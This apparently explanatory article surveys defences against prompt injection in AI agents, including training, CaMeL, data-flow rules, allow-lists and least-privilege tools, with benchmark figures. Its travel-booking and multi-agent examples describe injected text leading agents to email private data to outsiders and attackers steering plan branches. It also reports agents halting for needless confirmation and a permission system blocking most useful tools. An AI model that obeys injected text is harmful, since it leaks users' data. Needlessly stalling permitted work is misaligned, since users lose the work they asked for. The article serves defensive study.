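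A lower-ranked instruction therefore counts only if it is compatible with everything above it. But booking the trip to France doesn't conflict with emailing the conversation to a stranger, so this rule alone wouldn't exclude the email. The model must also learn that text from a tool has no authority to request new actions, or a higher-ranked message must forbid them.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts that a program could grade, such as a user's attempt to get a PIN that the system message protects. Some tasks penalised needless refusals. After training, the model resisted 100% of the injections in OpenAI's own fixed test, up from 44%. Many of these injections were designed to make an agent send malicious emails. On CyberSecEval 2, a public test, resistance rose only from 88% to 91%.

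Human testers then tried to make the model break its higher-ranked rules. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training, on 11.7% after it, and on 7.1% when a second copy of the model also checked the output. These tasks tested simple rules like the one about the PIN, so the percentages are not leak rates for tool calls. The training barely changed scores in science and mathematics, but the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in chat fell from 71% to 66%.

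The best comparison of task completion with and without a defence is between Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore instructions in data, and the original Llama. In Li and colleagues' tests, Meta SecAlign completed 55% of tasks when not under attack, and attacks on it succeeded 9.0% of the time. The original completed only 10% of tasks, and attacks succeeded 11.9% of the time. An agent that can barely do its own tasks may also fail to do the attacker's, so the small difference in attack success probably understates how much the training helped.

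The main objection to training is that the boundary between ranks is brittle and a lower-ranked request can still dominate (*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, 2026). Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion suggests that one reason is that the model may misjudge who is speaking before it applies any ranking. Training does cover every tool without anyone writing rules, and SecAlign shows that an agent can remain useful afterwards.

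### Fixing the plan before reading anything

CaMeL, a design from 2025, keeps outside text away from the model that chooses the actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. A planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and it writes a short program. A quarantined model reads web pages and emails but can't call any tools. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks each tool call against the developer's rules.

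For the France request, the program might look like this:

```
pages = search_hotels("France")
hotel = quarantined_model("Choose the best-rated hotel", pages)
book(hotel, account="1234")
```

A hidden line on a hotel page reaches only the quarantined model. It might distort the choice of hotel, but it can't make the program send an email, because the program has no email step. Outside text can't introduce actions that the program doesn't contain, a property security researchers call control-flow integrity.

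In the original tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, and add that CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of their five models.

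The fixed plan causes most of this loss of usefulness. If the traveller says "follow the hotel's instructions to complete the booking", the planner has to write the steps without seeing those instructions. All 60 of Li and colleagues' tasks were open-ended in this way, and CaMeL completed none of them. DRIFT, a later design, lets a model approve changes to the plan and completed 30% of the tasks, but an attacker can try to manipulate that model.

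Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted the design to agents that look at a screen and click. Their planner has to anticipate cookie notices, failed clicks and other surprises, so an average plan has about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of the best unprotected ones. An attacker still can't add a step to the plan, but can use a fake button to mislead the quarantined model into choosing a branch that suits the attacker, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering.

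The protection can fail when agents delegate work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction. The coordinating agent treated the database text as data, but then included it in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planner treated the whole request as the user's words and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

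The multi-CaMeL defence sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. With 949 attacks on each of five models, the average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every attack on GPT-5.5 failed even without a defence, so the test can't show how much CaMeL would add for that model.

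On a separate set of professional tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the drop with CaMeL was 13.4 points. This smaller drop partly answers the objection about usefulness, since better planners seem to foresee more of what a task will need. Better planning doesn't help when the next step depends on something no planner could predict.

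### Keeping private data out of a permitted call

A strict syntax check can't do this job. It can confirm that the tool exists, that every argument is present and that the recipient looks like an email address, but an email to a stranger containing the account number passes all of these checks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that restricting tools has the same weakness. If an agent may send mail, an injection can put sensitive data in a plausible message. A check has to consider where the data came from and who will receive it.

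CaMeL's interpreter tracks the origin of each value, so it can enforce rules on how data is used. Peters-Gill and colleagues give the example of a rule that an email may not contain anything derived from private data unless the recipient is allowed to read that data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) mentions that such checks block an altered recipient address.

Suppose the traveller also asks the assistant to email the hotel her account number for the deposit. The plan now has an email step, and the quarantined model reads the address from the hotel's page, where an attacker may have replaced it with his own. The developer has labelled the account number private and allowed only the traveller and the booking service to read it. The table shows how the fixed plan and the rule would treat four emails.

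| Email | Is it in the plan? | May the recipient read the contents? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation to a stranger, as hidden text requests | No | Never checked | Never attempted |
| The account number to the attacker's substituted address | Yes | No | Blocked |
| The account number to the hotel's real address | Yes | No | Blocked, although the traveller asked for it |
| The itinerary to the traveller | Yes | Yes | Sent |

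The rule stops both the theft and the deposit because both addresses come from an untrusted page and neither recipient has permission to read the account number. The developer could let the traveller approve the hotel's address, but then the protection would depend on her noticing a false address.

Neither Peters-Gill and colleagues nor Foerster and colleagues used such rules in their experiments, so their results measure the fixed plan and don't show how often a data rule would stop a leak or block a legitimate request. Data rules are also hard to write for an agent that operates a screen, because a click can do anything from close a notice to submit a form.

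Data can also leak through the choice of which page to open, as when ChatGPT revealed a user's age bracket. Other researchers found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect dependencies of this kind, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits the problem. They regard it as a software flaw that better tracking could fix. Closing every indirect route would be harder, since the timing or number of an agent's actions may also reveal information.

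### Restricting where calls go and what they can do

A developer can also block harmful calls that the model may write before they send anything out. An allow-list limits web requests to approved sites, and a chat window can block images from all other sites. Willison considers the outbound route generally the easiest of his three dangerous conditions to remove. In Lan and colleagues' simulation, an allow-list stopped every attempt to send out the key.

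Restricting where a model can send data limits some products more than others. A chatbot that blocks images from outside sites loses some pictures. A travel assistant that can open only approved sites can't book a room on a small guesthouse's own website, and an email tool limited to approved recipients is much less useful than ordinary email.

Approved sites can also pass data to an attacker, as happened with Microsoft Teams and Google Forms. The usual response is to narrow the rule. After its leak, Salesforce corrected its list and added a separate check on the links its agent writes, while Anthropic restricted web_fetch by full URL. Willison still calls it "a tricky proposition" to find domains that an attacker cannot use for exfiltration.

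Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. An assistant with no email tool can't email private data to a stranger, but it also can't send a traveller's itinerary to her family. Progent applies the principle to each tool call. A language model writes rules about which tools and arguments the task needs, and ordinary software enforces them. Progent's developers reported that attack success on the AgentDojo benchmark fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured a smaller drop, from 25.8% to 4.2%.

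Progent reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points in Ma and colleagues' AgentDojo tests. On Li and colleagues' longer tasks, it reduced completion without an attack from 53.3% to 6.7% with GPT-4o and from 51.7% to 25.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents in these tasks had more tools, and Li and colleagues found that Progent was poor at predicting which ones they would need. Its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful tool.

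An agent that lacks permission could ask the user for it. In Li and colleagues' first runs, agents often stopped to request confirmation and left the task unfinished, so the researchers told them to continue without asking. Users may also approve requests carelessly, as most of Anthropic's testers did. A developer could have the agent ask only before a few actions, such as sending private data to a new recipient, and show the user the exact address and contents. None of these tests measured whether users would read such requests.

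Limiting access can also reduce the damage when defences fail to stop a leak. Willison advises giving coding agents keys only to test accounts with strict spending limits. An attacker who steals such a key gets little of value.

### Why fixed attacks make a defence look stronger

Most of the attack rates above come from a fixed list of injections. If s(x) is the success rate of wording x against a defence, a test with n wordings reports their average:

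tested rate = [s(x₁) + s(x₂) + … + s(xₙ)] / n

An attacker who can choose his wording will look for the one with the highest s(x), whether or not it is on the test list. A filter that always blocks 99 of 100 test wordings and never blocks the other would have a leak rate of 1% in the test, but it would fail every time against an attacker who knew the exception.

A low attack success rate may also have little to do with the defence. Ma and colleagues' fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to that model would appear nearly perfect. Li and colleagues focused on older models because the training data of newer ones probably includes the standard attack wording.

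In tests, many defences were much weaker against attackers who could adapt than their scores against fixed attacks had suggested. Some defences that restrict an agent's actions or track its data held up better, but Narisetty and colleagues caution that few independent tests with adaptive attackers have covered them.

### What a guarantee assumes

A low attack success rate applies only to the attacks that were tested. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The rate rose more slowly than it would have if the attempts were independent.

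A guarantee rules out a kind of leak whatever the attacker writes, but only under certain assumptions. A test with zero successful attacks doesn't establish a guarantee. Even though none of Peters-Gill and colleagues' 949 attacks per model succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4%. Their stronger claim is based on how multi-CaMeL works.

| Guarantee | Assumptions |
|---|---|
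| Outside text can't add an action to the plan | The user's request is trustworthy, and outside text never reaches a planner, even through another agent |
| Private data reaches only permitted readers | The labels and rules are correct, and the interpreter tracks indirect dependencies |
| Web requests reach only approved destinations | Every request passes through the check |

The last guarantee prevents a leak only if no attacker can get the data from an approved destination. The first guarantee fails when the job-seeker pastes in an attacker's prompt herself, because CaMeL's planner would treat the attacker's text as part of her request and could include the leak in its plan. A rule about private data might still block the tool call if someone had labelled her personal details as private.
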